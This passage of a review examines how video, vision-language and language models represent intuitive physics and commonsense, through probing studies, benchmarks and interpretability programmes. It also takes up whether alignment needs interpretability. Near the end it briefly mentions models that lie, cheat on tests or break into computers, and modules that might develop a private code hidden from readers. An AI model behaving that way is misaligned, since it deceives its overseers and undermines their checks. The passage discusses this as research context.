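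The encoder uses far more than the two numbers, sine and cosine, needed to specify a direction. To count the features it uses, the researchers trained a probe, removed the dimensions that probe used, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until the probes failed. They found roughly 40–50 separate features for direction at the transition and up to 80 near the output, compared with about 20 for whether an event is possible. These counts depend on how poorly a probe must perform to be considered a failure.

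Steering gave a consistent result. The researchers edited each video's hidden states to try to make them indicate a direction of 90°, then checked the effect with a new probe trained on different videos. Before steering, the new probe's readings were off target by 83° on average. Editing the dimensions used by up to five of the original probes left the error above 50°, while editing those used by 20 reduced it to 12°. In language models, by contrast, steering along a single direction in the hidden states is often enough to change behaviour.

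Testing on a new probe guards against a result that holds only for the old ones. But the experiment, like Diera and Scherp's on word relations, measured only a probe's output, so it doesn't show whether V-JEPA 2 would now predict that the ball will appear somewhere else.

### Direction and possibility

Because probes for direction and for possible events start working at the same depth, one might rely on the other. Joseph and colleagues tested this by comparing the dimensions the two kinds of probe use. If direction takes up *k* of the *d* dimensions in the hidden states, then by chance alone it should contain this share of any other set of dimensions:

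expected overlap = *k* / *d*

At layer 8 of V-JEPA 2 Large, direction took up 136 of 1,024 dimensions, so the overlap with the dimensions for possibility expected by chance was 13.3%. The measured overlap was 12.9%. Overlap was also close to chance in other layers, and speed overlapped with possibility by about 3% or less. The average angle between the direction and possibility dimensions was about 70° in most layers, which is what unrelated sets of this size would give.

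The two abilities might still depend on the same computation. At the transition, some attention heads start attending mainly to nearby patches and moments. The researchers blocked short-range attention only in these layers and measured the effect on three tasks. In the table, a direction score of 1 is perfect, and one time step covers two frames.

| Attention blocked | Direction (R²) | Possible or impossible | Classifying images |
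|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Within 3 patches and 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Short-range attention clearly matters for both physical tasks and much less for recognising still images. Joseph and colleagues conclude that direction and possibility share a mechanism, but the table contains some evidence against this. Blocking attention over time reduced the judgement of possibility to guessing but left direction fairly easy to read. The combined block made direction almost unreadable and harmed the judgement of possibility less. The two tasks may therefore depend on different parts of the short-range attention. Blocking the same attention at other depths would help show how much these layers differ from the rest.

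### Whether the model has a physics engine

Cognitive scientists such as Peter Battaglia and Tomer Ullman have proposed that people judge physical scenes by running a rough simulation, like the engine of a video game. Such an engine tracks each object's position and motion and uses the same variables to answer every question. The rival view is that people use different rules and shortcuts for different kinds of problems. Joseph and colleagues compared the encoders with what one might expect from such an engine.

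| Expected of a physics engine | Found in the encoders |
|---|---|
| It works out acceleration from velocity | Acceleration is readable no later than velocity |
| It stores motion as horizontal and vertical velocity | Speed and direction appear separately |
| It uses direction to judge what is possible | The overlap is no greater than chance |
| It stores each variable in a few numbers | Direction takes up dozens of dimensions |
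| It stores motion with each object | Direction is readable from patches across the frame |

They conclude that the models use distributed representations specific to each task, which favours the view based on shortcuts.

Someone who thinks V-JEPA 2 contains a physics engine can answer several of these points well. An engine doesn't need to represent motion in any particular format. Joseph and colleagues compare the ring of direction neurons to the primate brain, so if such a ring is evidence against an engine in V-JEPA 2, it is also evidence against one in primates. Using dozens of dimensions doesn't imply dozens of variables. Finding another readable copy of the direction after removing one shows redundancy, but a simulation could run on redundant copies.

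The lack of overlap between direction and possibility is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a good judgement of possibility should not vary with direction. A cube that turns into a cone is impossible whichever way it is moving, and so is a ball that suddenly reverses. An engine could still use direction to reach that judgement, by comparing where the ball should be with where it is, and the probe would read only the result of the comparison.

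The defender could add that the study should have looked for the engine in the predictor. In V-JEPA 2, the predictor computes what comes next, while the encoder mainly describes what is there, and all the study's probes and interventions were on encoders. Its ball videos also involved no collisions, which an engine should be best at handling. The number of dimensions may not be a stable finding either. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) used the same method on IntPhys and found that only two or three directions carried most of the information about whether an event was possible. But its best probe reached only 70%, so there was less information to remove.

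If a physics engine can use any format, any number of dimensions and any layer, as these replies allow, then whether a model has one depends on how "engine" is defined. The results do count against a simple engine with a small, separate set of numbers for each object, but they leave open whether the model simulates events in a looser sense. An experimenter could test this by editing the encoder's output to change the direction of a hidden ball, then checking whether the predictor makes the ball reappear in the new place and whether surprise rises when the video doesn't show it there. For now, V-JEPA's poor results on collisions are a better reason to doubt that it has a general engine than the geometry of its hidden states.

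### Comparing ways of training

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, June 2026) compared the V-JEPA and VideoMAE families with LTX-Video, a *diffusion model*, which learns to generate videos by removing noise from them. It used two newer tests, IntPhys 2 and Minimal Video Pairs. IntPhys 2 has realistic scenes and moving cameras, and each scene comes in two possible and two impossible versions. A scene counts as correct only if both possible versions score as more plausible than both impossible ones, so guessing would get one in six right. Minimal Video Pairs counts a pair as correct only if the probe classifies both videos correctly, so guessing would get about a quarter right.

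The table compares linear probes with more powerful ones that use attention to follow events over time. It gives each model's best layer.

| Model | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attention | Pairs, linear | Pairs, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4% | 64.7% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6% | 66.0% | 47.9% | 94.4% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 36.6% | 58.8% | 43.2% | 92.5% |
| VideoMAE | 31.4% | 73.9% | 35.8% | 91.9% |
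| VideoMAE v2 | 51.0% | 58.8% | 36.0% | 89.9% |
| LTX-Video | 49.7% | 48.4% | 50.2% | 83.0% |

No training method did best on both tests, and larger models did not consistently do better. This weakens the claim that predicting hidden states is the key to learning intuitive physics, although LTX-Video trailed the others with the attention probe. The IntPhys 2 scores are imprecise because the final test had only 51 scenes and V-JEPA 2's score varied by about 12 points between training runs of the probe.

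The near-perfect scores on pairs should also be read with caution. Nearly all the pairs come from InfLevel and GRASP, and the probes trained on other pairs from the same set-ups, so they may have learned only what a violation looks like in each set-up. The probes' power alone doesn't explain the scores, because the probes scored 17% or less when trained on random labels.

Punzo and colleagues also shuffled the frames of the test videos. The attention probes' scores on pairs fell by 14 to 49 points, as expected if the probes follow the order of events. On IntPhys 2, most models' scores also fell, but V-JEPA 2.1's didn't change, so its probe must have used cues that don't depend on the order. In all the models, the information was weakest in the early layers and easiest to read in the middle or later ones. This is broadly consistent with Joseph and colleagues' findings, but Punzo and colleagues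 checked only four depths per model, too few to confirm a sudden jump at one third of the depth.

Two other studies also found IntPhys 2 much harder than the original. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) probed three diffusion models and four encoders, and all of them classified about 55–68% of single videos correctly. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) reports about 58% accuracy for a large V-JEPA 2 model, compared with about 98% for a four-way classification of the video's appearance. The 85–95% that Joseph and colleagues found may therefore hold only for simple scenes with a fixed camera. That would be a serious limitation, because learning that objects persist should be most useful when the camera moves and things constantly go in and out of view.

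### From the vision encoder to the language model

A vision-language model passes its vision encoder's hidden states through a *projection layer*, which converts them into a form the language model can take in. The language model then puts what the encoder detected into words. *Pixels to Principles* (Ballout, Jassim and Bruni, 2025) tested whether information about impossible events survives these steps, using three sizes each of InternVL 2.5, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen 2.5 VL, the largest of each having 72 to 78 billion weights.

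The researchers first asked the models whether videos from GRASP and IntPhys 2 were plausible. No model averaged more than 54% on either test, whereas people get about 80% on GRASP. The models could identify the basic contents of the videos. The largest Qwen model scored 99.7% on questions about the colour, shape and movement of objects in similar clips when the researchers compared the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers.

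The researchers then trained small probes on GRASP before the projection layer, after it, and at the end of the language model with either a short or a detailed prompt. Before the projection layer, the best probes reached 85.0% accuracy for the InternVL family, 80.2% for LLaVA and 70.8% for Qwen. In all nine models, accuracy was lower at the end of the language model, even with the detailed prompt, which explained what to look for, such as a dropped ball that stops in mid-air. Accuracy usually fell after the projection layer too, but it rose in two of the InternVL models. On IntPhys 2, every probe performed at chance, so the probes gave no evidence that the vision encoders captured the relevant information.

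Ballout and colleagues conclude that poor alignment between vision and language is the main bottleneck. The comparison between 85% and 54% overstates the loss, because the probe learned from thousands of labelled GRASP videos, while the model answered without any. A probe trained the same way on the language model is a fairer comparison, and it also did worse than the vision encoder's probe. But it used only the last layer, which mainly serves to predict the next word. The information might be easier to find in the middle layers, as it was in V-JEPA 2.

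The probes at the end of the language model still did better than chance, so some of the information gets that far without producing a correct answer. The study therefore suggests that the models have two separate problems on GRASP, losing information and failing to use what remains. On harder videos, the problem appears to start in the vision encoder itself. Researchers could test this account with an intervention, such as strengthening the difference between plausible and implausible scenes in the encoder's output and checking whether the answers improve.

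### Learning by interaction

Many psychologists think that children learn physical rules that carry over to new situations by building towers, not just by watching them fall. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models also learn such rules by interacting with objects. They trained Qwen3-VL, with 8 billion weights, on pictures of simulated towers of two to four blocks. Some models learned by trial and error, choosing how far to move a block and receiving a reward that depended on the result. Others learned from examples of the best answer.

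Both methods worked very well on the trained task, but neither produced skills that reliably carried over. Models trained to judge whether a tower was stable reached 94.3% accuracy by trial and error and 96.9% from examples. On 100 photographs of real wooden towers, they got 60% and 59%, less than people do. Models trained to centre the top block of a tower scored almost the maximum of 20 on that task, but slightly below zero when centring a block beside the tower, which takes the same kind of answer with larger distances.

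Some learning did transfer. Models that had learned to centre the top block became better at judging stability, although the paper gives two different figures for the interactive version, 62.4% and 78.8%. An older Qwen model that had learned the first task also learned the second with less training than a copy that hadn't been trained on the first. But the interactive method had no consistent advantage in transfer.

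The experiment is a weak test of the idea about children, as the researchers partly acknowledge. The model made one move per picture and never saw what happened next. In another version, seeing the results of two earlier moves didn't help either, but the model had not chosen those moves. A child building a tower sees it wobble, adjusts the block and tries again. The study leaves open whether long sequences like that would help a model.

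The researchers also probed the hidden states and found that they could read a tower's stability almost perfectly, even before any of this training. They describe this as competence that the model fails to turn into performance. But they also note that a few pixels along the middle of the picture are enough to predict the answer. The probe may therefore have found only the top block's position, which wouldn't show that the model represents the fact that an overhanging block will fall. The probes in *Pixels to Principles* could also have relied on visual details specific to each scene.

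### Scores of the most capable models

Recent commercial models do better than open ones on some physical tasks, but the results vary widely. In *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?*, Gao, Pi and colleagues (2025) built a 23-part test and ran 15 models on it. They tested the newest, such as OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 questions per part. In *WorldBench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the models tested on questions about motion, support and similar topics.

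| Task | Model | Score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRASP, plausible or not | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 53.7% | People about 80%, chance 50% |
| Comparing sizes | Newest models in Gao and colleagues | 92–100% | People 93% |
| Predicting the view after a driving move | o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81–85% | People 98% |
| Predicting collisions and sliding | Newest models in Gao and colleagues | 60–79% | Earlier models 47–60% |
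| WorldBench, questions on intuitive physics | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.7% | Slightly above chance |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have since replaced them, so the scores don't show what the best models can do now. The strongest models of 2026 score about as well as people on text questions about everyday situations, but that is poor evidence about video. In 2025, models could already compare the sizes of objects as well as people could, but they did much worse at predicting how those objects would move.

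Gao and colleagues also checked whether the errors came from misreading the picture. They tested four slightly older models, including GPT-4o, on only the questions for which the model had correctly identified the starting state. Accuracy on predicting what would happen next rose by at most 4 points, so misreading the picture explains little of the failure on these tasks. The models also linked unrelated properties. For example, they tended to judge that blue objects moved faster than green ones.

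## Research programmes and what each is trying to find out

Some researchers study everyday knowledge in neural networks to build machines that act sensibly in daily life, some to learn about the human mind, and others to find out what a model represents as true before people rely on it. A result that satisfies one group may not answer another's question. An engineer might be content with a model that answers every question about ice and fire correctly, but a psychologist would still ask whether it reaches those answers the way people do.

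| Programme | Question | What would count as success | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense AI | How can a machine reason sensibly about ordinary situations? | Good judgement in situations that nobody prepared it for | High scores on known tests don't guarantee good judgement elsewhere |
| Cognitive science | Where do human intuitions come from? | Models that predict new findings about people | Different processes can produce the same answers |
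| Propositional interpretability | What does a system believe and want? | A running list of its beliefs and goals | Nobody has an independent record to check the list against |
| Natural abstraction | Do different learners settle on the same concepts? | A way to predict which concepts they will share | The theorems assume conditions that real networks may not meet |
| Quasilinguistic representations | Can machines store knowledge in a form richer than text that people can still inspect? | A shared store that people can check and correct | The contents may be as opaque as hidden states |
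| Translation of hidden states | What does a hidden state contain, in plain words? | Accurate and complete descriptions | A fluent description can be false |

### Building machines with common sense

Yejin Choi treats everyday inference as a matter of language more than logic. A logical system needs rules for each kind of situation, whereas a language model can compose an inference about a situation nobody foresaw. Choi therefore argues that machines should express commonsense knowledge in ordinary language and generate inferences as they need them, which leaves no sharp line between knowing something and inferring it.

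Choi's group put this into practice with COMET, a language model trained on knowledge graphs such as ATOMIC. COMET then wrote inferences about events that the graphs did not contain. Later the group used a language model to produce the graph itself. GPT-3 wrote a large collection of everyday inferences, a second model filtered out bad ones, and the group trained a smaller model on the rest. This avoided the slow work of writing facts by hand, but any gap or bias in GPT-3 could pass into the new graph.

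DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced its Machine Common Sense programme in 2018. The programme funded some of Choi's work and had two strands. In the first, researchers tried to build systems that learn from experience what infants learn in their first 18 months about objects, places and other people's actions. They tested these systems partly with violation-of-expectation scenes. In the second, systems learned by reading the web and answered questions about everyday situations in words and pictures.

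The best general-purpose language models now do about as well as people on many text tests, which achieves much of what the second strand aimed for. The first strand's questions are still open, as the uneven results on video show. Even on text, the car wash items show that a model can have the relevant fact and still recommend a plan that ignores it. Researchers in commonsense AI can make progress on such failures by changing the training or the instructions, without finding out how the network represents the fact, so their successes reveal little about what happens inside it.

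### Using models to study people, and people to study models

Some cognitive scientists use models as evidence about which intuitions a learner could acquire without having them built in. V-JEPA, for example, has been used to argue against innate knowledge of objects. Others examine a model's internals for ideas about how people make a judgement. Difference vectors, for example, led to the suggestion that people tell impossible events from inconceivable ones by trying to imagine them.

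Such a suggestion becomes useful when researchers test it on people. If people rely on imagery for this, a second task that occupies their visual imagination should make them worse at it. That result would be better evidence about people than another correlation with a model's hidden states.

Researchers also make the comparison in the other direction, for example by giving video models tests designed for infants. Human judgements also set a stricter standard than right and wrong answers, since a good model should match people on which cases are borderline.

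This programme has produced models that predict graded human judgements and some of the disagreement between people. Its main difficulty is that a model may match people for reasons unrelated to how people think. Language models can pick up human judgements from written descriptions of them, and they are trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Models and young children both have trouble telling improbable events from impossible ones, but the distinction may be hard for any learner, or the two may struggle for unrelated reasons.

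### From a feature for fire to a belief about fire

Suppose a sparse autoencoder has a feature that is active whenever a text mentions fire. The feature would be active for "Fire heats water", "Water puts out fire", "Does fire heat water?" and "Suppose fire cooled water". Its activity shows that the text mentions fire, but not what the model represents as true of fire. Adding features for water and heating doesn't solve the problem, because all three could be active when the model processes "Fire does not heat water".

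Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers need to find *propositional attitudes* in AI systems. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that fire heats water, and an attitude is a way of relating to it, such as believing it, wanting it or supposing it. Knowing both matters for safety. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it might represent an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. If it represents a war, it might believe that the war has begun or have the war as a goal.

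Chalmers's aim is *thought logging*, which means building a system that lists another system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement that a certain move has an 80% chance of leading to a win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log is impossible, because anyone who believes that fire heats arguably also believes that either fire heats or the moon is cheese, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes that are active at the time, or letting users search for those that matter to them.

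The philosopher David Lewis posed a similar problem in 1974. He asked how someone who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl, but nothing about his mind, could work out what Karl believed, wanted and meant. Nobody can do this for a person, partly because nobody has all the physical facts. Researchers have nearly all the equivalent facts about a neural network, including every weight and hidden state, but they still lack a theory for inferring beliefs from those facts.

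Many philosophical theories of what a mental state represents use one or both of two conditions. The *information* condition is that the state correlates with the thing it represents. The *use* condition is that the state affects later processing and behaviour in a way that suits that thing. Probes mainly test the first and interventions the second. A belief that fire heats water would have to meet both, and getting there from a feature for fire takes at least three steps:

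1. The concepts must be bound together in the right roles, so that fire heating water differs from water heating fire.
2. The pattern must distinguish a claim that the model accepts from one that it only reads, questions or supposes.
3. Changing the pattern must change the model's other answers to match. If the model came to believe that fire cools, it should stop recommending a fire to boil water and start recommending one to make ice.

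Researchers have made some progress on the first step. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues (2024), who trained one probe to find names in a text, another to find countries, and a third to match each name with its country. Together the probes could recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". The third probe works because the hidden states for a name and its country have matching values along certain dimensions, which the researchers call a *binding subspace*.

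Applying this to commonsense would be harder. The text states where Greg lives, but it rarely states that fire heats things. Chalmers expects a network to hold standing beliefs like this one in its weights, and to have hidden states for them only when they become relevant. A log of hidden states would therefore miss most of a model's commonsense beliefs.

Other existing methods also fall short. Causal tracing tests propositions, but only one at a time, and someone has to choose each one beforehand. Sparse autoencoders can find concepts that nobody was looking for, but these are mostly not whole propositions. A model's written reasoning is already in sentences, but it can be incomplete or wrong about what led to the answer.

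People disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs at all. Chalmers largely avoids the dispute by defining *generalised* attitudes that don't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has a goal of 70. This is a reasonable way to start the research, but it makes it harder to say when a system has a belief. On the car wash items, for example, models' direct answers often suggest that they believed the relevant fact, while their plans suggest that they didn't. A thought log would need a rule for such cases, which arise often with commonsense knowledge.

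Chalmers expects the work to take decades. So far it has produced a clear account of what existing methods leave out, but no working log. Even a plausible log would be hard to check. Researchers know the true state of an Othello board or a short invented story, but they don't know what a model believes about the everyday world.

### Whether different learners settle on the same concepts

A thought log would be easier to write if models used the same concepts as people. The *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed, gives a reason to expect that they do. According to the hypothesis, the world can be summarized in ways that leave out most detail but still support good predictions, and a wide range of learners, including people and neural networks, use summaries from the same limited set.

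The hypothesis allows learners to lack some concepts. Someone who has never seen snow may have no concept of it, but should pick it up from a few examples. The hypothesis also requires the shared concepts to be fairly distinct from one another. For example, learners should track how fast a gear turns and how hot it is, rather than endless mixtures of the two. Wentworth supports the hypothesis by arguing that most details have no predictable effect at a distance. A mouse fleeing a cat needs to know where the cat is heading, but the position of each of the cat's hairs makes no difference to the mouse.

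#### What makes a latent natural

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a mathematical version of part of this idea. A *latent* is a variable that a learner doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Take two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, such as two photographs. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

*Mediation*: P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ)

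*Redundancy*: H(Λ | *X*₁) = 0 and H(Λ | *X*₂) = 0

Mediation means that once someone knows Λ, seeing one observation doesn't help to predict the other. H is the remaining uncertainty in bits, so redundancy means that either observation alone is enough to work out Λ. Wentworth and Lorell also allow small errors in both conditions, since few real cases meet them exactly.

Suppose two photographs show the same glass from opposite sides. Both reveal whether the glass contains ice, and each has its own background. If everything except the ice varies independently, the possible latents compare as follows:

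| Latent | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Whether there is ice | Yes | Yes |
| Whether there is ice, plus the first background | Yes | No, the second photograph doesn't show that background |
| The first background | No, the photographs still share the ice | No |
| Nothing at all | No | Yes, there is nothing to work out |

Only the first latent is natural. A learner who used the second would have a clumsier concept, but could still use it to work out whether there is ice.

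Wentworth and Lorell prove that this holds in general. Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂, and Bob's latent satisfies mediation. Bob's latent must then carry everything the observations share. If Alice's latent is natural, each observation reveals it, so it is part of what they share, and Bob's latent must determine it. Alice can therefore be sure that Bob has the information needed for her concept, whatever concepts he uses.

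Natural latents are also the only ones that come with this guarantee. Bob could use *X*₁ or *X*₂ itself as his latent, because each trivially satisfies mediation. For Alice's latent to follow from Bob's in both cases, she must be able to work it out from either observation alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Temperature is the standard example. Any fair-sized region of a gas at equilibrium gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and once someone knows the temperature, distant regions give almost no further information about each other. Wentworth and Lorell also work through an approximate case, in which someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then does the same again. The two batches usually give the same result. On average, one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's result, and the theorem guarantees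 that the coin's bias determines the result to within about 0.12 bits.

#### What critics have found missing

The theorem concerns idealised learners, and much of the criticism is about how real learners differ from them. One objection is that it deals only with information and does not cover how a learner encodes it. A well-encrypted message contains the same information as the original, but in practice nobody can turn one into the other without the key. Similarly, two networks could share a concept in the theorem's sense even though no probe could find it in one of them. Wentworth has accepted that the theory needs an account of encoding.

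Another problem is that the result depends on how someone divides the world into observations. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a wall. Either particle's position is enough to determine the side, so the side is redundant. But physicists can also describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, and the distance gives no information about the side. Wentworth replies that location is the natural way to divide up the physical world, because causes act locally. This is a good answer for temperature but a weaker one for abstract concepts such as number, since nobody can work out that a room contains three objects by examining one of them.

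Everyday categories raise a similar difficulty. A small patch of glaze could belong to a mug or a plate, so "mug" fails the redundancy condition for small patches, though it might meet it for the left and right halves of a photograph. Whether a concept counts as natural therefore depends on how the photograph is divided, which the theory doesn't yet specify. Many commonsense concepts are more like "mug" than like temperature in this respect.

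The theorem also assumes that the two learners make identical predictions. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, Wentworth and Lorell show how the result can fail when the predictions differ slightly. In their example, one person is almost certain that a cable copies a million-bit message perfectly, and another is almost certain that it outputs random noise. Each gives the other's view a chance of roughly 1 in 2⁵⁰. By a standard measure, their predictions differ by only about 50 bits, but the first person's natural latent is the whole message and the second person's is empty.

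This example is a bigger problem for the mathematics than for the hypothesis. Fifty bits is small compared with a million, but it corresponds to odds of about a quadrillion to one, so the two people disagree profoundly by ordinary standards. Two networks trained on similar photographs are unlikely to disagree this strongly about whether ice is cold. Wentworth and Lorell later found a way to construct latents that limits the problem, but the limit gets weaker as the number of variables grows.

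The programme's most serious gap is that by 2023, over three years after the work began, it had produced no major empirical tests, although Wentworth had begun the theory so that he could run such tests. Some critics also ask what would count against a claim about "most" learners, since its defenders can treat any network with unusual concepts as an exception. Evidence from other researchers, such as the partial overlap between vision models, is mixed.

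Researchers could test this directly by choosing one concept that meets both conditions on a set of images and another that fails the redundancy condition, then counting how many independently trained networks represent each. If the first concept were no more widely shared than the second, the conditions would not explain which concepts learners have in common.

### Storing knowledge in a language for machines

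Eric Drexler, then associated with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed changing where systems keep their knowledge so that people could inspect it more easily. His *quasilinguistic neural representations* are graphs in which the nodes, and sometimes the links, carry vectors. They resemble sentences, with vectors in place of words and a network of links in place of grammar. In ConceptNet, "fire" is a label and the links come from a short list of relations. In Drexler's version, the node for fire could be a vector that distinguishes a candle flame from a furnace, and its link to a drink could encode how quickly the fire would warm the drink.

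A system would keep these graphs in a store outside the neural network and look up entries by similarity, as some language models already do with passages of text. It could learn a fact by adding an entry, and people could correct the fact without retraining the network. This would avoid some of the side effects of editing weights. Several systems could also share one store.

The proposal rests mostly on analogies with language, human memory and existing systems that retrieve text. DeepMind reported in 2022 that one such system performed comparably to GPT-3 despite having a twenty-fifth as many weights. That is good evidence for external stores, but the system retrieved ordinary text, not graphs of vectors. Drexler expects the neural network to hold the skills and commonsense that a system uses constantly, and the store to hold more detailed knowledge. If so, the store would make knowledge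 of telephone numbers and chemistry easier to inspect, but not commonsense knowledge, such as that ice cools a drink.

It is also unclear how readable the entries would be. Drexler thinks that in the worst plausible case, people could tell that an entry was about stars and not molecules, but not what it meant. Labels alone wouldn't fix this. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* makes the point with a diagram in which the season affects rain and the use of a sprinkler, both of which can make a pavement wet and slippery. The labels make the diagram look easy to understand, but replacing "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings wouldn't change any of its calculations. To interpret a model, someone has to establish what its parts correspond to in the world.

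This is right about labels, but the title overstates the point. As one reader replied, a model with five unlabelled parts is much easier to understand than one with 5,000. Drexler's graphs could similarly help by breaking knowledge into pieces that researchers can test separately.

### Translating hidden states into text

Researchers can also try to translate a network's existing hidden states into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this developed at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. One module, the *verbaliser*, turns a hidden state into a few short paragraphs. Another, the *reconstructor*, predicts the hidden state from those paragraphs alone. If the prediction is accurate, the text must contain much of the information in the hidden state.

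Both modules start as copies of the model under study, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produces the hidden state. The verbaliser receives the hidden state in place of an ordinary token in its prompt. Training has two stages:

1. Another Claude model reads snippets of text and describes what a language model would probably be considering at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce these descriptions from the hidden states at those points, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse.
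2. The verbaliser writes its own descriptions of new hidden states, and the reconstructor turns each one back into a hidden state. The verbaliser gets a higher reward when the result is closer to the original, while the reconstructor learns to reduce the remaining error.

The second stage needs no labels or correct descriptions, so the verbaliser can mention things that nobody thought to ask about. The first stage is meant to keep the text readable. In early experiments without it, some runs produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

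#### How well it works

The main score compares the reconstruction error with how much the hidden states vary:

variation explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean)

If hidden states have an average squared distance of 0.50 from their mean, and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.70. The first stage of training typically gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and the second raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the three Claude models in the study.

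The two modules could develop a private code, so a high score doesn't guarantee a useful description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the text. They also ran five tests in which they could tell in advance what a hidden state should contain. All three models' descriptions became more informative during the second stage, but some gains were small. On a classification test, for example, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%.

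The researchers edited the descriptions to test whether the model uses what they mention. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about someone who grabs a carrot, and the description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrot to cheese, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model along the difference between the results. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house", but only about half of the attempts worked properly. This is some evidence that the model had planned its rhyme, and it goes further than a probe would because steering changes what the model writes.

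The method has also helped researchers trace strange behaviour. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

#### When a fluent description is false

The descriptions often make false claims about the text, and these did not become less frequent during training. For a passage about Korean royal history, one description named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Removing a true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false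 one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors.

Researchers can check such claims against the text, but they have no similar check for claims about what the model is thinking. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text. That description is too strong, because the verbaliser could add inferences that the hidden state doesn't contain.

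This is a particular problem for commonsense knowledge, because the verbaliser has that knowledge too. It could write that the fire will heat the drink when the hidden state contains only the concepts of fire and a drink. The reconstructor might not expose the mistake, because it can associate that sentence with the same hidden state. A description could also leave out the difference between a possible and an impossible event and still score 0.7, because that difference may account for only a small part of the variation.

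A test with altered facts could show whether a verbaliser is describing the model's representation or drawing on its own knowledge. Researchers could tell the model that fire cools whatever it touches in a certain story, then collect its hidden states as it reads about a drink placed over a flame. If the model's answers confirm that it represents the altered rule, an accurate description of those states should mention cooling, whereas a verbaliser relying on its own common sense would mention heat.

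The method takes a lot of computation, so researchers would have to choose carefully where to run such tests. For the version of Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights, the second stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each description is up to about 500 tokens long, so describing every token is impractical for texts of more than about 10,000 tokens. Researchers also still need probes and interventions to study how a model arranges its concepts, such as the loop formed by the days of the week, because the descriptions can't show this.

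## Does controlling a model require this understanding, or does it distract from alignment?

*Alignment* is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend, and a system that pursues something else is *misaligned*. Researchers disagree about whether alignment requires understanding what happens inside a model. Most of the dispute concerns *interpretability* in general, the study of models' internals for any purpose. Much of it is about *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to reverse-engineer a network by identifying its parts and explaining how they work together. The usual examples are models that lie, cheat on tests or break into computers, so arguments based on them may not apply to commonsense knowledge about things like cups and gravity.

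### From everyday words to hidden states

The case for studying commonsense knowledge in particular has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People state instructions and values in everyday concepts.
2. A model may have different versions of those concepts.
3. Its behaviour in familiar cases would not reveal the difference.
4. People therefore have to look inside the model to find the difference before it does harm.

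People rely on everyday concepts when they give instructions. Someone who tells a household robot to tidy the kitchen without breaking anything assumes that it can identify what counts as tidy and what breaks. Rules for chatbots use words such as "harm" and "honest" without fully defining them. But researchers know less about how models represent these abstract concepts, because experiments on models' internals mostly concern objects, physical events and relations between words. When Chlapanis and colleagues asked models for associations with concepts such as justice, the answers differed sharply from people's.

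Models' concepts can also differ from people's for ordinary things, at least in borderline cases. CLIP has a feature that groups swimming pools with billiards, and image classifiers group objects by appearance more than people do. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that such differences will be limited. At the other extreme, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Segerie, 2023) raises the possibility that a model's reasoning has no explanation that people could understand. The argument for looking inside a model is strongest between these extremes, where its concepts differ from people's but not so much that researchers may fail to recognise them.

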